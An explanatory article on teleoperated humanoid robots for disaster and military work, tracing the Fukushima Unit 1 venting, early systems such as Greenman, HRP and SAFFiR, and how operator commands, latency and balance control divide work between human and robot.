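# Teleoperated humanoid robots in disaster response and military work: how autonomy levels affect safety

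## What is a teleoperated humanoid, and why send one into danger?

A teleoperated humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body that a person controls from a distance. Developers intend it mainly for dangerous work, such as entering a damaged nuclear plant, searching a collapsed building or handling explosives. The operator stays somewhere safe and supplies most of the judgement, while the robot handles some functions itself, especially balance. How they divide the work affects how safe the arrangement is and for whom.

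### The valve in Unit 1

Much of the case for such machines goes back to the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast that belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March a tsunami knocked out the plant's power. Pressure rose inside the containment of Unit 1, the sealed vessel around the reactor, and the staff decided to vent steam and gas through a stack to keep the vessel from failing. Operators normally did this by pushing buttons in the control room, but without power somebody had to walk into the reactor building and turn valves by hand.

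*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the official inquiry's chapter on the plant from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes the attempt almost minute by minute. Managers calculated that a person could stay about 17 minutes where the radiation reached 300 millisieverts an hour, given an emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts. An air tank lasted about 20 minutes. The shift formed three pairs and left out its younger members. Phones no longer worked, so each pair had to come back and report before the next could leave.

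The first pair went in with torches at 09:04 on 12 March, found their valve on the second floor, opened it by a quarter as the procedure required and got out. One worker received a dose of 25 millisieverts. The second pair set off for a valve in the basement, but realised they might exceed the dose limit and turned back at about 09:30. The supervisor then called off the third attempt. The basement valve had an ordinary handwheel, which took no special skill to turn but required someone to stand next to it.

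In the end the staff opened a different, larger valve from the control room, using a small generator and a compressor they had found in a contractor's office. The pressure fell at about 14:30. At 15:36 an explosion, probably of hydrogen, tore open the top of the building and injured five workers.

*Robot to the rescue* (Pratt, 2013) argued that robots had missed the "golden hours" for limiting the disaster. Gill Pratt, who managed a robotics programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wrote that the vents stayed closed while hydrogen gathered and three reactor buildings exploded. According to the inquiry, however, staff had vented Unit 1 about an hour before it exploded. A robot that finished the second pair's job at 09:30 might have brought the venting forward by about five hours. That could have mattered a good deal, but nobody can say that it would have prevented the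 explosion. No robot arm could have fixed what the inquiry identified as the main cause of the delay. Until late on 11 March, the managers believed that Unit 1's emergency cooling was working, so they saw no urgent need to vent.

### Terms for who controls what

If a robot had gone down to the basement instead of the second pair, several terms could describe what kind of robot it was and how a person controlled it.

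*Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova) defines a *humanoid*, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, as a robot that senses with something like eyes, handles objects with something like arms and hands, and/or moves with something like human body motions. A robot need not meet all three criteria, so a torso with two arms on a wheeled base qualifies. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, also includes both wheeled and two-legged machines.

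A *degree of freedom* is one independent way a mechanism can move. A hinge has one, a human shoulder has three, and a humanoid has dozens.

*Teleoperation* is the control of a robot by a person at a distance, through a communication link. Sheridan used the word only for "direct and continuous control", in which the operator moves a joystick or wears a motion-capture suit and the robot follows. This narrower form is *direct teleoperation*. Under *supervised autonomy*, the person sets a goal, watches and can intervene, while the robot carries out all or part of the task. Pratt's examples of such commands are "take a step up the ladder" and "turn the valve clockwise". Under *full autonomy*, the robot chooses and carries out its actions within a mission without human input. A fully autonomous robot sent to relieve the pressure in Unit 1 would decide for itself which valve to try and what to do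 about a locked door.

Writers on military robots often describe the same division by the person's role. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, a human *on the loop* can watch and stop the robot, and a human *out of the loop* has no part in the action while it happens. These labels fit single actions better than whole robots. An operator who approves the command to turn the valve is in the loop for that decision, on the loop while the arm moves, and out of the loop for the small corrections that keep the robot balanced. Formal scales of autonomy attempt to describe such mixtures precisely. None of these labels guarantees *oversight*, meaning a person's practical ability to see what the robot is doing, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. For example, if the video arrives two seconds late, an operator on the loop sees the robot start to fall only after it has hit the floor.

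### The robots that went in

Fukushima Daiichi did get robots, though not on 12 March, and none of them was a humanoid. Kawatsuma, in *Nuclearized Robotics*, listed the operations by date for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), and Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, described the machines and their results for the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The main ones of 2011 were these:

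| Machine | Build | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete pumps | Long booms with remote control | Water for cooling, from 22 March | Steady injection, with the crew watching by camera from another building |
| Construction machines | Unmanned backhoes and dump trucks | Outdoor debris, from 6 April | About 20,000 cubic metres by November |
| T-Hawk | Small unmanned helicopter | Video of the reactor buildings, from 14 April | Several flights; engine-control trouble on 24 June |
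| PackBot | Small tracked robot | Video, radiation and air readings on ground floors, from 17 April | Repeated surveys |
| Talon, Bobcat, Brokk | Tracked robot, loader and demolition machines | Debris at Unit 3, from 10 May | Removal of highly radioactive rubble |
| Quince | Tracked robot for stairs | Water gauge in Unit 3's basement; surveys of upper floors | Failure in the basement on 24 June; useful surveys later |
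| Warrior | Larger tracked robot | Floor cleaning in Unit 3, July | Little effect on radiation |
| JAEA-3 | Wheeled robot with a gamma-ray camera | Search for radiation sources in Unit 2, 23 September | Identification of one strong source |

Pratt told Reuters in December 2013 that the robots sent to Japan "couldn't do anything other than observe". That is roughly right for the small American ground robots in the first weeks, but the pumps and construction machines did heavy physical work. The plant lacked a machine that could get deep inside a dark building and then work with its hands. In his summary, Kawatsuma credits the indoor survey robots with opening doors but lists no case of a robot turning a valve. The robots that reached Japan probably weren't strong enough to do so, according to Science News' *Designing robots to help in a disaster*.

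The PackBots were also late, entering Units 1 and 3 on 17 April, 37 days after the tsunami. Pratt blamed the weeks that plant staff needed for training. Japan had built its own robots for this purpose after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, but they did no better. *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system* (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017) reports that JAEA's robots were still in their containers in March 2011. The agency had no budget to maintain them and no trained operators, and a humanoid would have been no more useful in those conditions.

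Communication was the other recurring problem. Thick reinforced concrete and radiation shielding weakened radio signals, so several robots trailed cables, which limited where they could go. On 20 October, Quince surveyed the fifth floor of Unit 2, but on its way down a communication fault disabled it on the third floor.

DARPA (2015) concluded that responders needed robots for places too dangerous for people, and launched a contest, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, to speed up their development. Most of the robots entered had arms and legs.

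### Why give it arms and legs?

Engineers had designed the route to the basement valve for people. It ran through doors and down stairs to a catwalk, and ended at a wheel sized for a human hand. The main argument for a human shape is that a robot with human proportions can in principle go where a worker goes and use what a worker uses, "from screwdrivers to vehicles" in Pratt's words, without anyone rebuilding the site first. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for construction sites, chemical plants and contaminated areas in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*. According to Goodrich and colleagues, NASA sent its Robonaut 2 to the International Space Station partly because the levers, buttons and knobs there suit human-like hands.

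There are two other reasonable arguments for a humanoid body. Nobody knows what the next disaster will be, as Pratt stressed in Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Inspires Better Emergency-Response Robots*, and with a general-purpose robot, responders don't have to guess which specialized machine to buy. A human-like body may also suit the operator. Sheridan described the operator of such a robot as mapping its form and motions onto his or her own body, which is harder with a one-armed robot on tracks.

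However, Fukushima also provides evidence for using tracked robots. PackBots are compact enough for a person to carry, and Quince climbed to the fifth floor on tracks. Quince's record on stairs was mixed (obstacles on the steps in Unit 3 stopped it on 26 July), but that record doesn't show that legs would have worked better. For carrying a camera and a radiation meter along a corridor, a low machine on tracks has much less that can go wrong. A human shape is worth the added complexity when the robot has to climb a ladder, drive a vehicle, or climb over rubble and then use both hands.

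Prather and Keller put the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and they describe two-legged robots as working in a state of "managed instability". Even a small disturbance can make one fall, according to Rocking Robots' summary of the same study, *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. A walking humanoid also falls if it loses power, whereas a PackBot stays where it is because it is *statically stable*, meaning that it remains upright without active balancing. Engineers therefore lose their simplest safety measure, which is to switch the machine off. Most existing robot standards offer little help because they assume a machine that is fixed in place or statically stable.

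A humanoid's joints also make it hard to control. Darvish and colleagues describe humanoids as *underactuated*, meaning that the motors cannot directly command every movement of the body. A motor can bend the knee, but no motor sets the torso's height above the floor. The robot has to control that height by pushing on the ground with its feet, even while its hands are working. A humanoid has dozens of degrees of freedom, too many for an operator to command one by one. Goodrich and colleagues give this as one reason so few fully teleoperated humanoids existed when they wrote. The operator may not even know where every joint is, since the robot cannot feel its own limbs as a person does. Software can coordinate the joints, but the operator then supervises the robot instead of driving it, and supervision can fail in different ways.

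Humanoids have also been expensive. Pratt wrote in 2013 that the robots in DARPA's contest cost up to several million dollars each, without any hardening against a dangerous environment. The World (2015) quoted him on machines that cost around $1 million apiece and "can barely walk". Those were research prototypes, so their prices are a poor guide to what a humanoid costs now. But Prather and Keller judge that a balancing humanoid is still an order of magnitude more complex than the wheeled mobile robots already in production. Cost and complexity matter more in a disaster than in a factory, because a team that expects to lose robots has reason to prefer cheap ones. Of the twenty-odd robots in Kawatsuma's review of the emergency, two never came back.

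### Whose safety?

People who call a remote robot "safe" may have different things in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The plainest reason to send a robot is the operator's safety. Asama names reducing workers' radiation exposure as the top priority for remote machines at Fukushima, and teleoperation has a clear advantage here over sending people in. The protection is incomplete, though. To use JAEA-3 in Unit 2, operators had to carry it into the building. The robot and its camera weighed about 70 kilograms, so two people lifted it with grips and shoulder straps, along a route whose smallest opening measured 70 by 70 centimetres. Kawatsuma and colleagues expected the work to keep people in protective suits and full face masks for three to four hours. The control station was at the end of a 50-metre cable. Robots also came back contaminated and exposed the people who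 handled them.

The robot and its mission can be at risk even when the operator is safe. When Quince stopped on the third floor, nobody got hurt, but the plant lost its best stair-climbing robot. A broken robot mostly costs money, but a failed mission can be much worse, because a person may then have to go in or the job may stay undone. If a humanoid had fallen on the basement stairs on 12 March, its operator would have been unharmed, but Unit 1 would still have needed venting.

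The distance between operator and robot does not protect people near the robot or within reach of its actions. Goodrich and colleagues call people *bystanders* if they are present but have no direct part in producing the robot's behaviour. An evacuated reactor building may have no bystanders, but a rescue involves casualties and other responders. Prather and Keller warn that a failing humanoid weighing more than 60 kilograms can trap anyone underneath it. Military work may involve deliberately using the robot against people. Protecting bystanders can also conflict with the mission, since an operator who stops the robot at every doubtful moment spares them some risk but may never complete the task.

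A robot that does exactly what its operator wants can also harm people far beyond the range of its cameras. The venting of Unit 1 succeeded, but the plume it released raised radiation nearby to about 1 millisievert an hour, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. TEPCO had agreed with the prefecture to wait until the residents had left. Shortly after nine that morning, the plant's emergency centre gave the order to begin because a phone call to the Okuma city office had persuaded staff that the town was empty, but the inquiry found that people were still there.

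## How were the first humanoids for disaster and military work controlled?

Operators controlled nearly everything the first humanoids for dangerous work did. In 1983 a US Navy laboratory in San Diego assembled the Remote Presence Demonstration System, nicknamed Greenman, from a torso, a head and two arms. Its operator wore an exoskeleton, a jointed frame that measured the movements of their torso, arms and head, and the robot copied those movements, a method called direct teleoperation. Small screens inside an aviator's helmet showed the operator the view from the robot's two cameras.

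Greenman had simple claws, and the operator felt nothing when the claws touched an object. Each camera had a field of view of only 35 degrees. Even so, novices could handle objects with the robot without training, which supports the argument that a human shape suits the operator. This result is weak evidence about walking robots, since Greenman had no legs.

The Navy's next machine was TOPS, a human-shaped manipulator for undersea work. Shimamoto described its development in *TeleOperator/telePresence System (TOPS) Concept Verification Model (CVM) Development*. TOPS improved what the operator could see and feel. According to an online archive's page, *TeleOperator/telePresence System / Concept Verification Model (CVM)*, it doubled the field of view to 70 degrees and had an arm and hand that passed forces back to the operator.

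In Japan, the engineer Susumu Tachi had much the same idea in 1980. He called it *tele-existence*. The robot sends back sights, sounds and forces that make the operator feel present at the remote site. The idea became the basis of an eight-year government programme, begun in 1983, on robots for nuclear plants, underwater work and rescue in disaster areas. *Nuclear Inspection Centaur Robot*, another archive page, gives the budget as 20 billion yen, then less than $100 million.

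*Forty Years of Telexistence* (Tachi, 2019) describes a plan that Tachi and a colleague published in 1982. Several robots would work by themselves and report to a supervisory computer, which would pass selected information to one operator. The operator would give the robots short spoken commands. When a robot met a task it couldn't do, control would switch to tele-existence, and the operator would do the task through the robot's body. Today this would count as variable autonomy with a human fallback.

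The programme's humanoid, TELESAR, mostly tested the fallback, in which the robot copied an operator's movements. It could stack blocks and open valves this way, but not much more. Its own contribution was *impedance control*, which lets an arm give way a little on contact, so a small position error doesn't cause a hard shove. For work in poor visibility, Tachi's group overlaid a computer model of the surroundings on the camera picture. They built the model from design data and aligned it with the real scene using camera measurements. This could help in smoke, but the model may be wrong if an explosion has damaged the building.

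### Walking by map, handling by hand

Legged robots changed how work was divided between operator and robot. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry launched the Humanoid Robotics Project (HRP) in 1998 to develop robots for jobs including plant maintenance, construction, disaster relief and care of the elderly. ENR's *Japanese Robotics Research Team Develops Humanoid Equipment Operator* put the project's cost at $38.2 million over five years. In *Toward the Telexistence Next Generation*, Tachi called a completely autonomous robot for such work "clearly intractable" for both safety and engineering reasons, and he wanted one that combined autonomous and teleoperated control.

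The result was a walking humanoid controlled from a remote cockpit. The operator leaned on a seat in front of a wall of nine 60-inch screens and wore polarizing glasses to see the picture in depth. To make the robot walk, the operator opened a map of the room and used a three-dimensional mouse to mark where the robot should stand and which way it should face. Software planned a path, and the robot walked it. The seat moved with the robot, so the operator felt its steps, but the operator did not control them with their own legs.

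To handle objects, the operator switched to a head-mounted display, whose picture followed their head movements, and gripped two master arms. Each master arm had seven joints and could push back with up to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, so the operator felt the forces on the robot's arm. One operator therefore supervised the robot's legs but directly teleoperated its arms.

The test took place in a mock shop of 3.5 by 6 metres. The operator walked the robot around and used its hands to pick up a stuffed animal, stack blocks, slide open a glass door and put a can in a basket. Tachi, Komoriya and colleagues, in *Telexistence Cockpit for Humanoid Biped Robot*, called it the first experiment to control a two-legged humanoid by tele-existence. However, the room was tidy and already mapped. An operator who sees only the camera picture can lose track of where the robot is and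 which way it faces, a problem that matters more in a wrecked building. One of the cockpit's screens therefore showed a computer drawing of the robot in its surroundings, but this also depended on knowing the surroundings beforehand.

In a December 2002 test closer to disaster work, HRP-1S, a version about 160 centimetres tall and weighing 117 kilograms, sat in the driver's seat of a backhoe, drove it and dug with it outdoors. The robot wore protective clothing against rain and dust. According to *Success in Having a Humanoid Robot Drive an Industrial Vehicle Outdoors* (2003), a release from the national research institute AIST, Kawasaki Heavy Industries supplied the remote control, Tokyu Construction protected the robot from weather and vibration, and AIST's software kept it from toppling over. The operator used portable equipment near the robot and could either give it goals or have it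 copy movements.

AIST gave two reasons for using a humanoid driver instead of fitting remote control to the backhoe. The same robot could drive any vehicle without modification, and it could climb down to inspect the site or make a simple repair. The second advantage had not yet been achieved, because HRP-1S couldn't get into the backhoe by itself. Kawasaki's *Remote-controlled Robot Passes Driving Test* (2002) listed boarding, wireless control and measuring the robot's productivity as work in progress. Nine years later, unmanned construction machines cleared rubble at Fukushima without humanoid drivers.

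### How much of SAFFiR's test was autonomous?

The US Navy's firefighting humanoid was called SAFFiR, short for Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot, which suggests that it operated on its own. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) began funding it in 2011, and a team of students and staff at Virginia Tech built it with help from other universities. Fires at sea are especially dangerous because the crew has to escape upwards, where the heat also goes, and because a warship carries ammunition. Ships also have ladders, narrow passages and raised door sills, which make them a plausible place for a legged robot.

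*NRL Designs Robot for Shipboard Firefighting* (McKinney, 2012) described the original plan for the Naval Research Laboratory's shipboard firefighting robot. The robot would move through the ship and make decisions autonomously, but as part of a team led by a human. It would track what the leader was attending to and respond to pointing and hand signals. Hand signals are of little use in smoke, and *NRL Autonomy Lab Hosts Shipboard Fire Robotics Consortium* (Parry, 2014) quoted the project's fire-test officer, John Farley, on the importance of touch between firefighters in such conditions. Parry also reported a laboratory demonstration in March 2014, in which versions of the robot walked in simulated sea conditions and software searched for an open flame.

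The shipboard test followed on 3–5 November 2014 aboard the *Shadwell*, a decommissioned ship in Mobile Bay, Alabama, that the Navy sets on fire for research. SAFFiR was 178 centimetres tall and weighed about 65 kilograms. Robohub's *Virginia Tech students demo firefighting humanoid robot on US Navy ship* reports that the robot walked down a passage towards a sailor, stopped, turned, located the heat behind a door and, once the door was open, took a hose and sprayed the fire. The demonstration lasted five minutes.

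Accounts differ on who controlled SAFFiR. Defense One's *The Navy Has a Fire Fighting Robot* (2015) quotes a video in which Thomas McKenna, the manager in charge at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), said the robot had shown it could "autonomously handle the hose", aim it and put out the fire. The article then compares the system's remote operation to a drone's. ONR's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015) says that the robot could take steps and handle hoses on its own but took its instructions from researchers at a console. In that article, Brian Lattimer, who led the project at Virginia Tech, described "a human in the loop to allow an operator to intervene", though the term "on the loop" better fits an operator in that role.

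*Firefighter Earns Sea Legs* (Mackay, 2015) reports that Virginia Tech students sat near the robot, typed commands on a keyboard and watched what its cameras saw. One of them, John Seminatore, listed detecting and grabbing the hose among the tasks the team still wanted to automate. In Fire Apparatus Magazine's *U.S. Navy Improves Robotic Firefighter to Fight Shipboard Fires at Sea*, Lattimer said that an operator had guided the robot on the *Shadwell* by giving it motions to perform based on a video picture. Only after that did his team enable it to recognise a fire, judge the distance, detect that it was holding the hose and put water on the flames automatically.

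Lattimer had no obvious reason to make his own robot sound less autonomous than it was, so his account probably deserves the most weight. McKenna's claim may still be true in a narrower sense. Once someone had ordered a motion, the robot's software worked out how to move 33 joints without falling over. That was a real achievement on a floor that earlier fires had buckled, but it isn't what most people would understand by an autonomous firefighter. The division looks roughly like this:

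| Function | On the *Shadwell*, November 2014 | Later work or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Robot | Stairs, ladders and a rolling ship |
| Choice of movements | Operator, by typed order | Autonomous movement around the ship |
| Finding the fire | Robot's heat sensors, with an operator watching | Automatic recognition and distance |
| Grasping the hose | Robot's hand, on an operator's order | Automatic detection and grasping |
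| Aiming the water | Robot's arm, with an operator's guidance | Automatic aiming |
| Instructions for the mission | People | People |

The test was also easier on the robot than a real fire would have been. The robot hung loosely from a support to keep it from crashing if it misstepped. It stood at the compartment door in shop-bought rain gear, and Lattimer had stretched the hose to the door beforehand. Defense One reported a battery life of about 30 minutes, but a Navy photo caption in gCaptain's *Scientists Unveil Shipboard Firefighting Robot* describes the robot as tethered to a power source for the demonstrations. Burton (2015), a member of the team, identifies the robot on the *Shadwell* as THOR in the thesis *Development and Characterization of an Interprocess Communications Interface and Controller* and says that it could not operate untethered.

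The most important detail for safety is that the student operators sat close by, and a student stood behind the robot during the demonstration. The Navy's long-term aim was to keep sailors away from fire, but this test did not keep people away. It also did not try out a long or unreliable link, which had caused so much trouble at Fukushima. The test on the *Shadwell* showed that a humanoid could walk to a small fire and put it out under close direction. This was worth showing because the team had "never used a real hose, never actually sprayed water" before, Seminatore told Robohub.

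ONR wanted more autonomy afterwards, but it still wanted people involved. It said in its release that even a more intelligent SAFFiR would take instructions from sailors and "fire bosses" at a distance. McKenna called the goal a "hybrid force" of humans and robots. Virginia Tech dropped "autonomous" from the name of its next version, the Shipboard Evaluation Android with Dynamic Operator Guidance, or SEADOG. Lattimer's team doubled the torque in its knees for stairs and ladders, and fitted arms that limited how hard they pushed on anything they touched, a feature that developed from the impedance control in TELESAR. The limit protects people next to the robot even if the operator hasn't noticed them.

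Development of the shipboard robot fell behind schedule. McKenna told Defense One in 2015 that a viable robot was five years away and that buying it and putting it on ships might take another five. The U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot (SAFFIR)* (2021) reported that ONR had moved on to two new prototypes, NADIA and DRACO, which put more emphasis on mobility and autonomy and were expected to be ready for experiments within a year. Moving a robot safely around a ship had turned out to be a large research problem in itself, one to be solved before the robot could fight fires.

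### A test dummy and its descendant

Defense One remarked that SAFFiR looked a bit like Atlas, a humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics. Atlas descended from PETMAN, a robot the US defence department had commissioned from the same company to test clothing that protects soldiers against chemical weapons. PETMAN served as a moving mannequin that walked, crouched and sweated inside a suit while sensors checked for leaks. It needed a human body because the suits were made for one, and a realistic test required the fabric to stretch and rub as it does on a person.

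Boston Dynamics drew on PETMAN to build Atlas, which DARPA funded for its Robotics Challenge. The contest's stated purpose was not combat. A Virginia Tech team was also preparing for the contest and, according to Burton, had planned to use THOR for both the Navy and DARPA. THOR could not do some of the contest's tasks, so the team built a successor that had stronger legs and could operate without a power cable.

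### A driver for now, a supervisor for good

In the walking robots, engineers had to automate balance first, because an operator at a screen can't feel a robot begin to tip. They next automated walking to a chosen spot, at least where the robot had a map, as in the HRP cockpit. Operators kept close control of the hands for longer, because objects vary more than floors do. A hose, a can and a jammed valve each need a different grip and a different test of success.

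This order of automation is awkward for disaster work. The functions automated early get the robot to a valve, but the operator must still control the robot to turn it. The operator therefore most needs a good link and a good view at the end of the robot's journey, usually the deepest point inside the building.

The Japanese and American sponsors seem to have expected that people would eventually stop controlling the robots continuously but would still direct them. Tachi's 1982 plan kept a person to take over when a robot got stuck, and the Navy's kept one to lead the team. A team leader needs to know what the robot is doing and be able to tell it to stop. Someone who may have to take over its arms also needs a cockpit, recent practice and a link fast enough for direct control, even if the robot needs help only once a month.

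## How does an operator's command become a humanoid's movement?

An operator who wants a humanoid to reach for a valve may move their own arm, push a joystick or mark the valve on a screen. In each case, software has to turn the command into movements of dozens of joints while keeping the robot upright. According to Darvish and colleagues, most finalists in the DARPA Robotics Challenge used a similar sequence of steps. The software first fits the command to the robot's body, then adjusts it for balance, works out what the whole body should do, and drives each motor. An operator who steers the limbs has to send commands many times a second over a link with little delay, while one who only names a goal can send a command once a minute.

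### One reach for a valve

*From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*, by Mainprice, Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues, describes the whole process from command to movement for a valve task. The robot was DRCHubo, a humanoid from the Korean institute KAIST. During tests, operators in Worcester, Massachusetts, controlled the robot in Philadelphia over an ordinary internet connection with the usual delays and dropouts.

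The robot scanned its surroundings with a laser and sent back a *point cloud*, a 3D picture made of measured points. The operator dragged a computer-drawn disk onto the valve in this picture and adjusted its position, tilt and size to match. This took 41.6 seconds on average. A rough match took 9.3 seconds and was enough for walking the robot up to the valve. The operator also chose how far to turn the valve and which arm or arms to use.

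Software then had to find a posture that put the hands on the wheel. This calculation, called *inverse kinematics*, works back from where the hand should be to joint angles that would put it there. Usually more than one posture works, because the robot can raise its elbow, bend its knees or lean. For a round valve, DRCHubo's software tried different grips around the rim and chose the one that allowed the largest turn. A planner then searched for a path that avoided collisions and kept the robot balanced throughout. The planner took roughly one to three seconds for each part of the task.

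*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the trouble their team, WPI-CMU, had with inverse kinematics on the Atlas robot it entered in DARPA's contest. One method tended to produce wild arm motions, and another ruled out too many useful positions. Planning became much easier once each arm had seven joints instead of six, because the software had more ways to reach the same point.

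DRCHubo's operator watched a simulated robot perform the plan and sent the plan to the real robot only after a colleague, acting as captain, had approved it. A human was in the loop until the arm began to move. Software on the robot then passed 200 intermediate positions a second to the joint controllers, which compared each joint's angle with its target and corrected the motor 1,000 times a second. The operators were now on the loop at best, watching a small black-and-white picture that the robot refreshed every two seconds.

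DRCHubo's planner dealt with balance before the arm moved, whereas WPI-CMU's Atlas used *whole-body control*, which keeps recalculating during the movement. The controller takes the desired motions of the hands, feet and centre of mass, and finds the joint commands that come closest to achieving them all within physical limits such as joint strength. For example, the hips may move back to compensate when the arm reaches forward. The controller relies on sensors in the joints, torso and feet. These measure the robot's posture well but its position in the room less accurately, because small errors add up as it walks.

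Mainprice and colleagues had meant to automate more of this. They tried software that fitted the disk to the valve, but the scan was so sparse that the operator often had to supply several starting guesses, and placing the disk by hand was faster. They also built an automatic error detector, which was right 88 per cent of the time on another robot. An experienced operator watching the camera could easily detect errors more accurately, so they went back to using the operator.

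### Suits, gamepads and targets on a screen

With a motion suit, the operator simply reaches out. The system then has to fit that reach to a body of a different size, which engineers call *retargeting*. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HuMiT*, do this with consumer equipment: a virtual-reality headset, two hand controllers and two trackers strapped to the lower legs. Their robot is a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, with 29 joints. At the start of a session the operator stands in a set pose, for example with both arms stretched out, while the software compares the length of each limb with the robot's. It then multiplies every position by the ratio α:

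p(robot) = α × p(human)

If the operator's arm is 60 centimetres long and the robot's is 45, the scaling factor α is 0.75, and a 40-centimetre reach becomes 30 centimetres. The valve isn't scaled, so the operator has to watch the robot's hand and keep correcting its position until it reaches the wheel. DRCHubo's operator had measured the valve's position beforehand and depended much less on a live picture.

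HuMiT passes on only the positions and angles of the wrists and ankles, plus the height and speed of the pelvis. A neural network turns these into targets for all 29 joints, replacing the separate steps of inverse kinematics and whole-body control. The network learned in simulation to follow recorded human motion without falling.

To measure the delay, Cao and colleagues filmed the operator and the robot together at 200 frames a second and timed matching movements. HuMiT's median delay over 16 movements was 65 milliseconds, compared with 120 for an earlier system called TWIST2 and 245 for another, SONIC, in the same test. Most of SONIC's delay was by design, because it buffers 200 milliseconds of the operator's motion to look ahead. HuMiT was quick enough for the operator to catch a tossed ball with the robot's hands.

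*ExtremControl* (2026) reports similar delays of 64 milliseconds with a headset and 54 with wired motion capture. It attributes much of the usual delay to the joint controllers. A controller that aims only at the target's current position lags behind a moving target, and adding part of the target's speed to the calculation saved about 70 milliseconds. *Teleopit* (2026) reports delays of 50 to 150 milliseconds for four kinds of command over Wi-Fi, though for one of them timing ended when a hand moved on a display.

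Such figures are a poor basis for ranking systems. *ExtremControl* estimated TWIST2's delay at 234 milliseconds from published videos, almost twice what Cao and colleagues measured on their own equipment. HuMiT's 65 milliseconds covers only the trip from operator to robot, with both in the same room. At a disaster site, the link would add delay in both directions, and the operator would have to wait for the camera picture before correcting a mistake.

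The main kinds of input compare roughly as follows:

| Input | What the operator supplies | What the link must carry | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion suit or headset | Continuous movement of the arms or whole body | Fast commands and a live picture, with few gaps | The operator's floor differs from the robot's |
| Gamepad | Direction and speed, usually for one part of the robot at a time | Steady commands and a live picture | A humanoid has too many joints for the buttons |
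| Target on a screen | An object to grasp or a place to stand | Occasional scans and short commands | Slow setup, and trouble with unfamiliar objects |

Darvish and colleagues list further problems with wearable equipment. Magnetic fields and slipping straps distort the measurements from suits with inertial sensors. Headsets often cause motion sickness when the robot walks, because its cameras shake with each step and nothing steadies the picture as human eyes would.

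Gamepads suit the tracked robots that responders already own. According to Boston Engineering, which led a study of operators for DARPA, operators usually control these robots with joysticks and buttons, and need enough bandwidth for live video. On a humanoid, a gamepad works well for walking in a chosen direction but poorly for coordinating two arms. When Mainprice and colleagues commanded DRCHubo's movements directly, without the motion planner, the task took significantly longer.

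Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that operators wanted to switch quickly between levels of control, from moving a single joint to starting a whole task. For example, marking a valve on a screen is a good way to get the robot's hand to it, but if the wheel jams, the operator may want to control the arm directly and try something that nobody programmed.

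### Why the robot has to balance itself

All these methods leave most of the balancing to software on the robot, because a remote operator would usually be too late. A standing humanoid behaves much like a stick balanced on its end. Whether it is about to fall depends on where its centre of mass is and how fast it is moving. Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, set out a way to combine the two. (Jerry Pratt, of the Florida research institute IHMC, is not the Gill Pratt who ran DARPA's programme.) The *capture point* is the place on the ground where a walking robot would have to step to come to rest. For a simplified robot whose centre of mass stays at a constant height,

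capture point = x + v/ω, with ω = √(g/h)

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its horizontal speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 1 metre, ω is about 3.1 per second. Suppose the centre of mass is directly above the ankle but moving forward at 0.3 metres a second. The capture point is then almost 10 centimetres in front of the ankle. If that spot is still under the foot, the robot can stop itself by pressing down with its toes. If it is beyond the toes, the robot has to take a step or fall.

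An error in balance feeds on itself. Let d be the distance between the capture point and the point where the foot's push on the ground is centred. If the push stays where it is, the distance after t seconds is

d(t) = d(0) × exp(ωt)

An error of 2 centimetres therefore grows to nearly 10 centimetres in half a second, and to about 46 centimetres in a full second. A remote correction could realistically take half a second, because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, according to Darvish and colleagues, and a link can easily add another 200. By then the robot would probably need to step. A controller on the robot can respond within milliseconds, before the error grows much.

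### HERMES and the feeling of falling

MIT's HERMES robot is an attempt to use the operator's sense of balance, because people can lean into a stuck valve or a heavy door without calculating anything. Souza Ramos, Wang and Kim (2015), in *A Balance Feedback Human Machine Interface for Humanoid Teleoperation in Dynamic Tasks*, introduced a device that captures the operator's movements and pushes back on the operator's body. They hoped that the operator would learn how the robot behaves and that the robot could then exert large forces about as well as a person.

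The team measured the robot's centre of pressure, or weight distribution, to give the operator a sense of its balance, according to Neuroscience News' *Human Reflexes Helps Keep Bipedal Robot Balanced*. Darvish and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind in which the force on the operator's torso increases as the centre of pressure nears the edge of the area under the feet. The operator responds by shifting their weight, and the robot copies the shift.

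HERMES stood fixed in place, however. It would probably have tipped over if it had stepped while copying its operator, according to Robohub's *Two legged robot mimics human balance while running and jumping*. The MIT group therefore built Little HERMES, a torso with two legs about a third of the size of an adult. A small body falls faster than a large one, just as a pencil is harder to balance than a broom, so the robot could not simply copy the operator's timing. Ramos, who developed the system, treats both bodies as simple pendulums and scales one to the other. The force on the operator is

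F = m(H) d(H) ω(H)² × [ v(R) / (d(R) ω(R)) − v(H) / (d(H) ω(H)) ]

H stands for the human and R for the robot, m is mass, v is the speed of the centre of mass, and d is a length that reflects body size. Dividing each speed by d and ω makes the speeds of the person and the small robot comparable. The force holds the operator back if the robot falls behind and pushes the operator on if it gets ahead.

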